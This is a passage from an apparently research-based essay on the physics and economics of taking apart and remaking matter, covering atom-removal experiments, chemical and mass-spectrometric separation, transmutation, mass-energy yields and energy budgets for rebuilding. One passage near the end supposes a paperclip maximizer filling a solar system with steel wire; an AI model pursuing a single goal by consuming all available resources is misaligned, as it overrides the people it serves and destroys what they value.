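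According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler told the charity evaluator that his proposal "does not include the concept of a 'universal assembler'" able to make any possible object. Some structures, for instance, would be too unstable to exist half-built, just as an unfinished arch falls down without scaffolding.

### Assembly does not imply disassembly

So far, every machine for rearranging atoms has started with purified molecules or a prepared surface. People who waited before choosing their goals would start with old factories, power plants and perhaps a solar system already turned into wire. Even if Drexler's factory worked perfectly, that would not show they could take these things apart, because dismantling lacks some of the advantages of building.

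One difficulty is finding out where the atoms are. A factory that has placed every atom has a record of their positions, but a machine dismantling a rusty pump would have to measure them. Microscopes that show single atoms on a surface generally can't image what lies deeper in the object, so the machine would have to scan again after removing each layer. The structure can also change during this process. A plan of the pump would help with its main parts, but it would not show every crack, speck of dirt and patch of corrosion.

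*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that removed silicon atoms one at a time, using the same upside-down microscope at the same company. The removals were very successful, but the experiments also illustrate the difficulty. The original tool was erratic on bare silicon. In 197 attempts, it left its carbon pair behind 107 times, and in many other cases it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The researchers then replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which bonded more strongly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. The team used it to cut out an L shape by removing about ten atoms in sequence.

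The tool succeeded in all 163 attempts, but its true failure rate could still be nearly 2%. The company also hopes to sell the technology, has filed patents on it and has not made the underlying data public, so independent replication would be valuable. So far, the tool has only removed atoms from a clean silicon crystal whose structure was known in advance. Blue and colleagues also found that the remaining atoms sometimes moved. When they removed silicon atoms from two neighboring rows, the atoms beside the gaps formed a new pair across the trough between the rows. In other cases, a loose atom stayed on the surface and they had to remove it separately.

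Strong bonds are another obstacle. To pull an atom out, the tool has to hold it more tightly than its neighbors do, or at least break its bonds one at a time. Silicon was a favorable case. Blue and colleagues give figures of about 2.2 to 2.6 electronvolts (a unit of energy suited to single atoms) to break each bond between silicon atoms, and about 5.2 to break the bond between the tool's carbon and the captured silicon. Diamond and many ceramics hold their atoms more tightly, so they would need other tools, and nobody knows whether a suitable tool exists for every atom in every setting.

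After a successful removal, the tool has a silicon atom stuck to its tip. The experimenters could switch to a fresh tool, but a machine that dismantles a kilogram of silicon would have to clean or replace its tools about 2 × 10²⁵ times. This is a new form of Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem, since a tool that grips strongly enough to remove an atom must then release it.

The waste is also mixed. Drexler's factory can sort its feedstock because its designers know which molecules will arrive and can shape a pocket for each. A discarded phone contains dozens of elements in plastics, glass, solder and alloys. Some fragments would react with the tools or each other, and others would evaporate and contaminate the vacuum. A machine could discard the unfamiliar fragments, but it would then convert less of the phone.

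Living things avoid some of these problems. A person can digest a fish without a map of its atoms, because enzymes recognize a few standard kinds of bonds and cut the proteins into the same twenty or so amino acids that the human body uses. But this works because fish and people are made of nearly the same parts, and it fails on objects made of very different materials, such as a frying pan.

Engineers could copy the idea by making products from standard parts. *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory* (Freitas, 2006) suggests that products might consist of reusable "nanoblocks", which a machine could cheaply separate and reassemble, recovering most of the energy used to make them. A civilization that expected to want different products later could build this way from the start. However, blocks that separate easily may be weaker or heavier than a solid structure. People who build for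 reuse might therefore lose to a rival who builds only for performance, and if they copy the rival's designs, they won't have blocks to reuse.

### Vaporizing, dissolving and sorting

A civilization could also avoid most of these problems by destroying the structure completely. At several thousand degrees, even the most heat-resistant materials vaporize. The operator doesn't need to know how the atoms were arranged, because the heat destroys the arrangement and leaves a mixture of elements to sort.

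A mass spectrometer can sort atoms by mass. It charges each atom by stripping an electron, then accelerates the atoms and sends them through a magnetic field. Heavier atoms with the same charge curve less, so they land in a different place. Laboratories routinely identify tiny samples this way. During the Second World War, the American atomic bomb project used large machines called calutrons, which worked on the same principle, to produce tens of kilograms of enriched uranium.

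Calutrons also show the drawbacks. Charged atoms repel one another, which limits how many can travel in one beam without blurring it. A kilogram of iron with one electron missing from each atom carries about 1.7 million coulombs of charge, so a one-ampere beam would need 20 days to sort it. Mass alone doesn't always identify an element, since the most common isotopes of argon and calcium have almost the same mass. Breaking every bond and charging every atom also takes far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for separating the mixture.

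Chemical methods are usually gentler. Acids can dissolve many metals, and a refinery can then recover them one at a time by turning each into a solid or plating it onto an electrode. Different materials need different treatments, and the acids need recycling. Melting scrap takes less work but separates it less completely. Steelmakers who melt old cars can't easily remove the wiring's copper from the liquid steel.

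The convertibility claim can therefore be partly true with technology much less advanced than Drexler's machines. A hospital doesn't need atomically perfect beams, and a civilization could turn wire into beams with furnaces and rolling mills. It could reduce stranger objects to their elements and make ordinary materials from those. Molecular manufacturing would extend the range of products and might make the work far cheaper, but nobody has shown by how much. The cruder methods also use energy to destroy structure that more skillful disassembly could preserve for reuse.

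Molecular manufacturing rearranges atoms but does not change one element into another. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research effort led by Freitas and Merkle, expects a diamond-building factory to run mainly on simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas or acetylene. A kilogram of ordinary steel wire usually contains less than ten grams of carbon, and almost all the rest is iron. Unless the factory's owners could turn iron into carbon, they would need another source of carbon to make diamond from.

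## Elements, transmutation and turning mass into energy

The number of protons in an atom's nucleus determines which element it is. Carbon has six and iron has 26. Chemical reactions rearrange only electrons, so they can't turn iron into carbon. Someone with steel wire who wants diamond has to find carbon elsewhere, redesign the product to use iron, or change the nuclei.

### What the Sun and Earth's crust contain

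The Sun holds more than 99.8% of the solar system's mass. *The Chemical Composition of the Sun* (Bergemann, Lodders and Palme, 2025) gives the solar figures below. The figures for Earth's continental crust are rougher because its composition varies from place to place.

| Element | Share of the Sun's mass | Share of the crust's mass |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 73.9% | 0.14% |
| Helium | 24.5% | less than 0.000001% |
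| Oxygen | 0.67% | 46% |
| Carbon | 0.28% | 0.02% |
| Iron | 0.13% | 5.6% |

Most of the rest of the crust is silicon (28%) and aluminum (8%). Astronomers disagree about how much of the Sun is heavier elements, and Bergemann's group is among those with higher estimates. Hydrogen and helium make up over 98% of the Sun by either the higher or lower estimates.

A ton of solar gas contains 739 kilograms of hydrogen, 245 kilograms of helium and only 2.8 kilograms of carbon. A one-ton diamond beam would take all the carbon in about 360 tons of the gas. Average rock is an even poorer source, with about 200 grams of carbon per ton. The total supply is still enormous, since the Sun's carbon has more than 900 times the mass of Earth.

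In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) consider an extreme example, a civilization that wraps a galaxy in a balloon of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, to stop gas from escaping. The balloon would weigh as much as 1.8 million Suns. They take carbon to be 0.46% of the available matter, so the builders would have to mine about 400 million solar masses of stars or gas, or make the carbon by fusing several million solar masses of lighter elements. They doubt it would be worthwhile, because the gas it saved would weigh only about ten times as much as the balloon.

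### Replacing scarce elements with common ones

A civilization that lacks one element can often use another. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, believed that enough energy would make this possible almost everywhere. In *Energy as an Ultimate Raw Material*, Weinberg (1959) considered how humanity could live once a growing population had reached the limits of finite resources. He spoke of "burning the sea" and "burning the rocks", which meant getting fusion fuel from seawater, and uranium and thorium from ordinary rock. A ton of average crust contains about ten grams of thorium and three of uranium. If reactors could split all of it, they would release about 10¹² joules, as much as burning more than 20 tons of oil.

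In *The Age of Substitutability*, Goeller and Weinberg (1976) extended the idea to materials in general. They argued that a society with plentiful energy could live on nearly inexhaustible materials, such as iron, aluminum, magnesium, glass, cement, wood and plastics, with little loss in its standard of living. People who need a pipe or a wire usually don't care which element it contains. Aluminum, for example, conducts electricity about 60% as well as copper of the same thickness, so a thicker aluminum cable can replace a copper one. Earth's crust contains over a thousand times as much aluminum as copper.

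Goeller and Weinberg made a few exceptions. One was fossil fuels, which also supply the carbon and hydrogen for plastics, although a society with enough energy can make hydrocarbons from carbon dioxide and water. Others were phosphorus and some trace elements that crops need. No redesign can remove phosphorus from a wheat plant, because the plant's DNA and the molecules that carry energy around its cells contain it.

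But an irreplaceable element isn't necessarily about to run out. In the 1970s the Institute of Ecology predicted that known potential supplies of phosphorus would be exhausted before 2100. Resources for the Future's *A worst case approach to mineral availability* disputed this, and attributed many such fears to confusion over the meanings of words and the assumptions of forecasters. A ton of average crust contains about a kilogram of phosphorus, more than a human body does. Farming washes phosphorus into rivers and the sea but doesn't destroy its atoms, so people could recover it, though concentrating such a dilute element would take work.

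The main criticism of Goeller and Weinberg's approach is that it assumes both the energy and the substitutes will be available. In *On the Practical Limits of Substitution*, the physicist Robert Ayres writes that economists have assumed, "basically for convenience", that people can improve every technology and overcome every barrier. Past successes don't show that a substitute exists for every use. Lighting progressed from torches dipped in animal fat to candles, oil lamps, gaslight and electric bulbs, which seems to support the economists, but someone had to discover each of these. Ayres thinks that both extreme optimism and extreme pessimism about substitution conflict with the facts, and partly with physics.

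A technologically mature civilization that could run on fusion would have a good answer to the part of this criticism about energy. The part about substitutes would still apply, because some properties belong to only one element and engineering can't give them to another. Helium, for instance, stays liquid at lower temperatures than any other element. For most ordinary purposes, though, a builder needs a material that is strong, light or conductive enough, and common elements can supply that. A hospital, for example, can be made mostly of steel, glass and concrete.

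### The energy cost of changing an element

If no substitute will do, the remaining option is transmutation, turning one element into another by changing its nuclei. The energy involved depends on the masses of the atoms. A nucleus weighs slightly less than its protons and neutrons would weigh separately, because they gave off energy when they joined and that energy had mass. The figures below give each atom's mass divided by its total number of protons and neutrons, in units of one twelfth of the mass of a carbon-12 atom.

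| Atom | Mass per proton or neutron |
|---|---|
| Hydrogen-1 | 1.00783 |
| Helium-4 | 1.00065 |
| Carbon-12 | 1.00000 |
| Iron-56 | 0.99884 |
| Gold-197 | 0.99983 |
| Uranium-238 | 1.00021 |

Turning an atom into one with less mass per nucleon (proton or neutron) releases energy, and the reverse requires it. By *E* = *mc*², a difference of 0.001 atomic mass units per nucleon corresponds to about 9 × 10¹³ joules per kilogram. Iron-56 has the lowest mass per nucleon of any atom, so fusing light nuclei releases energy up to about iron. Building heavier nuclei generally requires energy, and splitting the heaviest, such as uranium, releases some.

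An owner of hydrogen and helium who wants carbon could fuse three helium nuclei into one carbon nucleus, which releases about 6 × 10¹³ joules per kilogram. Old stars do this in their cores at about 100 million degrees. Two helium nuclei first form a beryllium nucleus, which nearly always falls apart within about 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, so a third helium nucleus has to hit it before then. No one has built or credibly designed a reactor that could do this in bulk. The owners of such a reactor would have to deal with surplus energy, because making a ton of carbon from hydrogen, by way of helium, would release as much energy as humanity now uses in about ten hours.

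Someone who has steel wire and needs carbon would have to spend at least 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram to turn the iron into carbon, the energy from burning about 2,500 tons of oil. No known method does this cleanly, because fast particles break iron nuclei into a mixture of fragments. Fetching carbon from an asteroid would take far less energy. Some asteroids are a few percent carbon by mass, and moving a kilogram of it across the inner solar system takes less than a billion joules.

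### Gold from lead and mercury

Physicists have made new elements in particle accelerators and reactors for about a century. The Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator at the European laboratory CERN, turns lead into gold as a side effect of experiments that collide lead nuclei. Most of the nuclei miss one another. When two pass very close, a brief, intense pulse from each one's electric field can knock a few protons and neutrons out of the other. Lead has 82 protons and gold has 79, so a lead nucleus that loses three protons becomes gold.

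The ALICE Collaboration (2024), in *Proton emission in ultraperipheral Pb–Pb collisions at √sNN = 5.02 TeV*, measured how often this happens. It counted the events in which three protons came out with at least one neutron and used a computer model to link them to gold, which its detectors could not identify directly. The model predicted the rate of three-proton events to within the measurement uncertainty, but underestimated the rate of events with one or two protons by 17–25%.

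According to CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC*, the collider's four main experiments produced about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018, with a total mass of 29 trillionths of a gram. Each nucleus lasted a tiny fraction of a second before it hit the beam pipe or other equipment and broke up. At the highest rate CERN reports for the ALICE collision point, 89,000 nuclei per second, making a gram of gold would take about a billion years.

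Marathon Fusion, a company, has proposed a method that would make tons of gold. *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons* (Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi, 2025), a company preprint, describes the method and reports results from computer simulations. Nobody has built the machine, and no fusion plant yet supplies electricity.

The reactor would fuse deuterium with tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each fusion consumes a tritium nucleus and releases a fast neutron. Tritium is so scarce that the plant has to make its own by letting neutrons hit lithium. One neutron makes only one tritium nucleus, and some neutrons are inevitably lost, so every such plant needs a material that turns one neutron into two. Designers usually choose beryllium, lead or lithium.

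Rutkowski and colleagues would use mercury-198, an isotope that makes up 10% of natural mercury. A neutron with more than about 9 million electronvolts of energy can knock another neutron out of the nucleus. Neutrons from this kind of fusion start with 14.1 million electronvolts, while few neutrons from fission come close to 9 million. The collision leaves mercury-197, which decays into stable gold with a half-life of 64 hours. Both neutrons can then make tritium, so the gold is a by-product of a step that the plant needs anyway.

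In the main simulation, a plant with a thermal power of 1,500 megawatts made almost three tons of gold a year, about one gold atom for every two fusion reactions. It also made 1.19 tritium nuclei for each one it used. But it needed 622 tons of mercury-198 and turned less than 0.5% of it into gold each year. The gold would be slightly radioactive at first. Rutkowski and colleagues calculate that an ounce would have to sit for almost 18 years before it was less radioactive than a banana.

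They estimate that gold could double the revenue of a fusion plant. *Self-subsidizing Mercury Remediation with Fusion Reactors* (2026) presents the same idea as a way to get rid of toxic mercury, and estimates an increase of up to three times. It also proposes converting heavier mercury isotopes by knocking out several neutrons in turn. Goeller and Weinberg asked in their article's subtitle what people would do when the mercury ran out. Mercury is now largely a disposal problem, and Rutkowski and colleagues report that the European Union expects to dispose of 11,000 tons over 40 years.

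Even if the scheme works, it would do little for general convertibility. Turning mercury into gold is unusually easy because mercury has only one more proton than gold and one step in the chain happens by itself. Carbon and iron, by contrast, differ by 20 protons. With the scheme, a civilization with many fusion plants could still make useful amounts of a few rare elements from suitable neighbors in the periodic table. Plants with a total thermal power of 1.65 trillion watts would make about 3,300 tons of gold a year, matching the output of the world's mines in 2024.

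### How much energy a kilogram can yield

Matter can also serve as fuel. A kilogram of anything has a total energy of *mc*², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, but the share that people could release depends on the process. The last column of this table shows how much fuel each process would need to supply the roughly 6 × 10²⁰ joules that humanity uses each year.

| Process | Share of mass released | Joules per kilogram | Fuel for one year |
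|---|---|---|---|
| Burning gasoline | 0.00000005% | 4.6 × 10⁷ | 13 billion tons |
| Splitting uranium-235 | 0.09% | 8 × 10¹³ | 7,500 tons |
| Fusing hydrogen into helium | 0.7% | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | 940 tons |
| Fusing hydrogen into iron | 0.9% | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 750 tons |
| Accretion, non-rotating black hole | 5.7% | 5.1 × 10¹⁵ | 120 tons |
| Accretion, fastest-rotating black hole | 42% | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 16 tons |
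| Full conversion | 100% | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 7 tons |

These are ideal yields, before any losses in capturing the energy. The figure for gasoline leaves out the mass of the oxygen it burns with. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 80% of the energy that fusing it all the way to iron would, so a civilization would gain relatively little by going further.

In accretion, matter spirals into a black hole. Gas that approaches a black hole usually has some sideways motion, so it forms a rotating disk. Friction heats the disk, and as the gas radiates this energy away, it moves inward. Around a black hole that doesn't rotate, matter in the last stable orbit has √(8/9), or about 94.3%, of its original energy left, having given up about 5.7%. Rotation allows stable orbits closer in, which raises the yield, to a theoretical maximum of 42%.

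Astronomers observe accretion in quasars, the extremely bright centers of some distant galaxies, but using it as a power source is speculative. The nearest known black hole is about 1,500 light-years away, and nobody has a detailed design for a power plant around one. Any matter that falls in is also lost as building material, along with its remaining free energy.

The share of a star's usable energy lost as starlight depends on the process a civilization uses to extract that energy. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass during its lifetime, and conclude that this is a small loss to a civilization that can convert mass into energy. But fusing the hydrogen in a star like the Sun into helium could release only about 0.5% of the star's mass. A civilization limited to that process would lose roughly an eighth of its supply as starlight.

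### Why ordinary matter doesn't turn completely into energy

A conservation law explains the gap between 0.9% and 100%. Protons and neutrons belong to a family of particles called baryons. Physicists count each baryon as +1 and each of their antimatter counterparts as −1, and call the total the baryon number. No experiment has found a process that changes this total. Baryons make up more than 99.9% of the mass of ordinary matter, and the proton is the lightest of them, so it cannot decay into lighter particles without changing the baryon number.

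Fusion and fission conserve baryon number, since they only regroup protons and neutrons or turn one into the other. They can release the small differences in mass between arrangements as energy, but the baryons remain, so fusing a kilogram of hydrogen leaves about 993 grams of helium.

A proton and an antiproton have a total baryon number of zero, so they can annihilate, leaving no baryons and releasing all their mass as energy. But there are no known large natural stores of antimatter, and because baryon number is conserved, anyone who makes an antiproton must also make a proton or another baryon. Antimatter could store energy very compactly, but it wouldn't be a source of energy, because making a kilogram of it takes at least as much energy as its annihilation with ordinary matter will return.

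Baryon number may not be perfectly conserved. Many theories that try to unify the forces of nature predict that protons eventually decay. Sandberg and colleagues say this would take 10³⁴ years or more. At that rate, a kilogram of hydrogen would lose one proton about every 17 million years, which is too slow to be useful as a power source. Some of these theories also predict magnetic monopoles, heavy particles that could make protons decay quickly on contact, but nobody has found one. The standard theory of particle physics also allows baryon number to change at temperatures like those just after the Big Bang, but no one knows how to create and use such conditions.

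Black holes offer another possible way around the law. According to general relativity, an outside observer can learn only a black hole's mass, rotation and electric charge, not how many baryons went into it. Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that black holes should slowly give off radiation and shrink. If he was right, someone could drop iron into a black hole and get nearly all of the iron's mass back as radiation, however many baryons it contained.

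Physicists widely accept Hawking's calculation, but they have never observed this radiation from a real black hole. Large black holes would also be far too cold to be useful. One with the mass of the Sun would have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a kelvin, so it would now absorb more energy from the faint background radiation of space than it emitted. Smaller black holes would be hotter and brighter. One weighing a billion kilograms would be a powerful energy source, but it would be hundreds of times narrower than a proton and would evaporate within a few decades. No known technology comes close to creating such a black hole, or to continually pushing matter into so small a target against the outgoing radiation, and using it would require both.

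A less speculative idea is to extract the rotational energy of a large black hole, which can account for up to 29% of its mass. This uses established physics and doesn't depend on Hawking radiation, but it doesn't turn arbitrary matter into fuel because it only recovers energy already in the rotation.

### Building material and fuel

Bostrom's claim that matter could serve almost any goal is much stronger for matter used as building material than for matter used as fuel. Common elements can do most jobs, and fusion could in principle make carbon or oxygen from the hydrogen and helium that dominate the universe. Stars are already doing this, and Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that after about a trillion years, elements other than hydrogen and helium will make up 20% of ordinary matter by mass. The serious exceptions are uses that depend on a rare heavy element and conversions of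 iron back into lighter elements.

Elements are less interchangeable as fuel. Bostrom counted matter as a form of free energy, which is reasonable for hydrogen, but neither fusion nor fission can get any net energy from iron. Only a civilization that could exploit a black hole or break the conservation of baryon number could use iron as fuel.

Most of the universe's mass is also in forms that are hard to use for either purpose. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that in a region about 300 million light-years across, dark matter makes up 85% of the mass and thin gas between the galaxies 14%. Stars make up less than 1%, and planets and other solid bodies about a thousandth of a percent. Dark matter might release energy by annihilating with itself, but nobody knows what it consists of. Sandberg and colleagues don't expect anyone to build structures from it.

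People can use much of their hydrogen as fuel and still have building material left. Fusing it into helium uses up less than 1% of its mass, and the helium could later be turned into carbon. Feeding matter to a black hole yields far more energy but destroys it as building material, so people who don't yet know whether they will want structures or power have a reason to wait. A group that has filled its solar system with steel wire, as a paperclip maximizer might, has plenty of good building material but almost no nuclear fuel in it. To rebuild the wire into something else, the group would need energy from another source, such as its star.

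## The energy cost of taking apart and remaking

The argument for waiting works only if rebuilding uses a small part of the owners' free energy. To turn one large structure into another, they may have to separate mixed substances, change chemical bonds, arrange atoms and lift matter against gravity. Physics sets a minimum energy for each task, and today's machines often need far more.

### The minimum work of separation

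Carbon dioxide makes up about 420 parts per million of the air, so one mole of it (44 grams) is spread through about 2,400 times the volume it would fill as a pure gas at atmospheric pressure. In principle, a piston could slowly draw the gas into a cylinder through an ideal membrane that lets only carbon dioxide through, compress it, and push it out at atmospheric pressure. The work of drawing the gas in and pushing it out cancels, so the net work is only what it takes to compress the gas to 1/2,400 of its volume.

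At temperature *T*, a mole of gas in volume *V* has a pressure of *RT*/*V*, where *R* is the gas constant. If the substance makes up a fraction *x* of the mixture, adding up the work over the whole compression gives

*W* = *RT* ln(1/*x*).

At 298 kelvin (25 °C), *RT* is 2.48 kilojoules per mole. Extracting carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million therefore takes at least 19 kilojoules per mole, and extracting a gas at one part per billion takes at least 51. The second gas is 420,000 times more dilute, but its minimum is less than three times as high because each tenfold dilution adds only 5.7 kilojoules per mole.

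The formula applies to removing so little of the gas that its concentration hardly changes. Removing all of it takes more energy per mole, since the last molecules are the most dilute, but the increase averages only 2.5 kilojoules per mole.

The same reasoning applies to a thoroughly mixed heap of scrap. If the heap contains equal numbers of atoms of ten elements, separating them completely takes at least *RT* ln 10, or 5.7 kilojoules per mole of atoms. For atoms about as heavy as silicon, that is 0.2 megajoules per kilogram, about enough to charge a phone four times. This excludes the energy of any chemical bonds between the elements.

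### What separation costs in practice

According to *Solar Air-to-Fuel Technologies for a Circular Carbon Economy* (2026), extracting pure carbon dioxide from today's air takes at least 0.44 gigajoules of work per ton, while current plants use between 5 and 9 gigajoules of energy. Their second-law efficiency, the minimum work divided by the energy they use, is therefore between 5% and 9%. This understates their performance a little, because much of the energy they use is heat. Heat at 100 °C can do work equal to only about a fifth of its energy, so plants that run on it waste less free energy than the totals suggest.

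One cause of the inefficiency resembles Smalley's "sticky fingers". To capture carbon dioxide quickly when it is so dilute, a plant needs a chemical that reacts readily with it. Such chemicals often hold the gas tightly, so the plant has to use a lot of energy to release it.

The plant also has to process the other gases in the air. Even if it caught every molecule of carbon dioxide, it would need about 1.5 tons of air for each kilogram captured. *Direct air capture of CO2* (2021) compares capture from air with capture from the exhaust of a coal plant, which is about 12% carbon dioxide. The minimum work is about three times as great for air, but the contact surface needed between the gas and the capturing material is nearly 300 times as large.

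The chemical engineer Thomas Sherwood found a similar pattern in 1959 when he plotted the prices of various materials against their concentrations in their sources, using logarithmic scales. The points lay close to a straight line, with price roughly proportional to dilution. On such a line, a substance at one part per billion costs a million times as much as one at one part per thousand, although its minimum separation work is only three times as high.

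Gold mining illustrates why. A good ore today may contain one gram of gold per ton. Separating a kilogram of gold from such ore takes at least about 0.2 megajoules, but a mine first has to grind a thousand tons of rock. Grinding takes roughly 50 megajoules per ton, so this step alone takes about 50,000 megajoules, or 250,000 times the minimum.

Engineers disagree about how far such experience predicts the performance of new machines. In *Economic and energetic analysis of capturing CO2 from ambient air*, House, Baclig and colleagues (2011) studied existing separation plants. They concluded that air capture would probably need more than 400 kilojoules of work per mole, about 20 times the minimum, and would cost around $1,000 per ton of carbon dioxide. The US National Academies later noted that this estimate did not describe a specific technology, because House and colleagues had applied typical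 second-law efficiencies to the minimum work. A 2011 American Physical Society report, which analyzed a particular liquid system, estimated $641 to $819 per ton.

Critics called House and colleagues' reasoning circular. They argued that the only fundamental reason for air capture to cost more than capture from exhaust gas is about 10 kilojoules per mole of extra minimum work. Their argument is more relevant to a technologically mature civilization, because no law of nature requires the waste in today's plants. Still, any machine has to bring the dilute substance to the point of capture. Fans that push air gently waste less energy, but they need a larger plant or more time.

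Most bulk materials don't come from very dilute sources. Ayres (2005), in *On the Practical Limits to Substitution*, counts twelve abundant elements that make up 99.23% of the mass of the continental crust. A builder who can manage with these elements rarely has to grind a thousand tons of rock for a kilogram of product.

### Changing chemical bonds

Aluminum is one of the twelve, but it occurs in the crust in compounds with oxygen and other elements. Smelters start from alumina, a purified aluminum oxide. Splitting alumina into aluminum and oxygen at room temperature takes at least 29 megajoules of free energy per kilogram of metal. That is about 70 times the minimum for separating a kilogram of carbon dioxide from the air, so breaking chemical bonds can take much more energy than separating a mixture.

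Aluminium smelters worldwide use about 50 megajoules of electricity per kilogram of metal, plus about 0.4 kilograms of carbon electrodes, which would release another 13 megajoules if burned. Counting both, their second-law efficiency is a little under one half. This is far higher than that of air capture because a smelter works on a concentrated material and nearly all of its input takes part in the reaction.

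The smelter stores 29 of the 63 megajoules in the metal and wastes the other 34. A battery that lets aluminum react with oxygen can recover some of the stored energy. But the owners of an aluminum building can't use the energy stored in its beams and keep the building, so they should count all 63 megajoules when they plan it.

Rebuilding a material can take much less energy than breaking all its bonds. Separating a kilogram of graphite into single carbon atoms takes about 60 megajoules, but joining the atoms again as diamond returns nearly all of it. The difference in free energy between graphite and diamond is only about 0.24 megajoules per kilogram. A machine that used the energy from each new bond to help break an old one could in principle use close to this amount, while a furnace that vaporized the graphite and let the vapor cool would lose the full 60 megajoules.

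Iron atoms are bound less tightly for their weight, so vaporizing steel wire takes only about 7 megajoules per kilogram, plus the furnace's heat losses. The owners may not need to vaporize it, because most of the iron is already metal, and melting it takes little more than one megajoule per kilogram.

### Putting atoms in order

To turn a heap of pure elements into a hospital, someone has to put the atoms in the right places. This also takes a minimum amount of energy, even if no bond is stronger at the end than at the beginning.

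In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy a computer has to dissipate when it erases one bit of information. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, derive his result from the second law. A memory cell with random contents might hold either 0 or 1. After the computer resets it to 0, only one possibility is left, so the cell's entropy has fallen by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The entropy of something else must rise by at least as much. If the surroundings at temperature *T* take up the entropy, they receive at least

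*kT* ln 2

of heat, and something has to supply that energy as work. At 300 kelvin this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Fixing the position of an atom that could be in any of 1,024 places takes ten times as much energy as fixing one that could be in either of two, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. At ten bits per atom, ordering the 5 × 10²⁵ atoms in a kilogram of carbon takes at least 1.4 megajoules, or about 27 phone charges. Ten bits is only an illustration, but measured entropies for ordinary matter are similar, at about five bits per atom for solid iron at room temperature and 27 for argon gas.

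Landauer's bound and the formula for compressing a gas are two ways to calculate the same minimum work of separation. Separating carbon dioxide from air confines each molecule to 1/2,400 of the space it could have occupied, which amounts to about 11 bits. At 298 kelvin, Landauer's bound then gives 19 kilojoules per mole, the same as the compression formula. The energy budget for a real project should therefore include this work only once.

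Experiments have supported Landauer. In 2012, Antoine Bérut and colleagues used a laser to hold a microscopic glass bead in one of two positions, which served as a bit. The more slowly they erased the bit, the closer the average heat released came to *kT* ln 2. The economist Kozo Mayumi had earlier argued that the equivalence of information and entropy has no basis in physics, partly because a number of bits is a pure number while entropy has physical units. But Boltzmann's constant converts one into the other.

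The bound applies only to erasing information. As Sandberg and colleagues explain, a computer can in principle store its intermediate results, copy out the answer and then run backwards to its starting state, which avoids nearly all dissipation. A civilization could therefore design its hospital using very little energy. Correcting errors still takes energy, because every correction moves an unknown error somewhere else, and the machine eventually has to erase it. A machine that scans an old pump to find its atoms also fills its memory with measurements, and it uses energy when it erases them to make room for the next pump.

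Bennett and colleagues note that the same thermodynamics applies to a civilization that wants to arrange matter in particular ways, such as into art on the scale of a galaxy. Friction then plays the role that errors play in a computer. In practice, friction may dissipate much more energy than the ordering requires, since ordering can take as little as 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, less than a hundredth of the energy of a typical chemical bond.

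### Lifting matter out of gravity

If the material is part of a planet, somebody also has to lift it. The work to carry a thin layer of mass d*m* far away from a sphere of mass *m* and radius *r* is *Gm* d*m*/*r*, where *G* is the gravitational constant. The first layers are the hardest to remove, because the planet's pull weakens as it shrinks. Adding up the layers of a uniform planet with mass *M* and radius *R* gives its gravitational binding energy,

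*E* = 3*GM*²/5*R*.

Pulling Earth apart against its own gravity would take about 2.2 × 10³² joules if its density were uniform. Its dense core raises the figure to about 2.5 × 10³² joules, which the Sun emits in roughly a week. That is about 42 megajoules per kilogram of Earth's mass, less than it now takes to smelt a kilogram of aluminum.

Smaller bodies are far easier to take apart. For a given density, the energy needed per kilogram grows with the square of the radius, so an asteroid 100 kilometers across takes about a thousand joules per kilogram. Wire floating freely in space would need almost none, because its former owner supplied the energy when dismantling the planets. The wire keeps that energy unless it falls back together.

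Stars are much harder to take apart. Lifting a kilogram of gas from the Sun's surface to a great distance takes 190,000 megajoules, but fusing the hydrogen in that kilogram into helium could release more than 2,000 times as much energy. A civilization with suitable reactors could therefore mine the Sun and keep almost all of the fusion energy.

### The bill and the fuel

We can now draw up an energy budget for material that doesn't have to be lifted out of a star, using one example of each kind of energy use.

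| Cost | Example | Minimum, megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Carbon dioxide from air | 0.44 |
| Chemical bonds | Aluminum from alumina | 29 |
| Order | Ten bits per atom of carbon | 1.4 |
| Gravity | Average for the whole Earth | 42 |

The total is about 73 megajoules, although no real kilogram would require all four. An allowance of 100 megajoules per kilogram is therefore generous for an ideal machine that works on anything up to the size of Earth.

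A kilogram of hydrogen releases 6.4 × 10¹⁴ joules when it fuses into helium. With a budget of about 10⁸ joules per kilogram rebuilt, that is enough to rebuild 6,400 tons of other matter. Rebuilding an Earth's mass of wire would take 6 × 10³² joules, less than a trillionth of what the Sun could release by fusing its hydrogen.

Real machines waste energy, but even at 1% efficiency, one kilogram of hydrogen would supply enough to rebuild 64 tons of material. If waste multiplied the total energy needed by 250,000, as grinding does for gold, rebuilding a kilogram would still use only about 4% of what a kilogram of hydrogen could release.

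The comparison is less useful to owners who lack the right fuel. Nobody knows how to build a reactor that burns ordinary hydrogen, which fuses very slowly even in the center of the Sun. Present designs need deuterium, which makes up only about one in 6,400 of the hydrogen atoms in seawater. Fully burning all the deuterium in Earth's oceans would release about 1.7 × 10³¹ joules, enough on the same budget to rebuild a bit more than twice the mass of the Moon, or less than 3% of the mass of Earth. To rebuild the rest of Earth, a civilization would need to collect sunlight or find more fuel elsewhere.

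The budget also leaves out transmutation. Turning a kilogram of iron into carbon would take at least a million times as much energy, or about a sixth of what a kilogram of hydrogen yields by fusion.

### Georgescu-Roegen's fourth law

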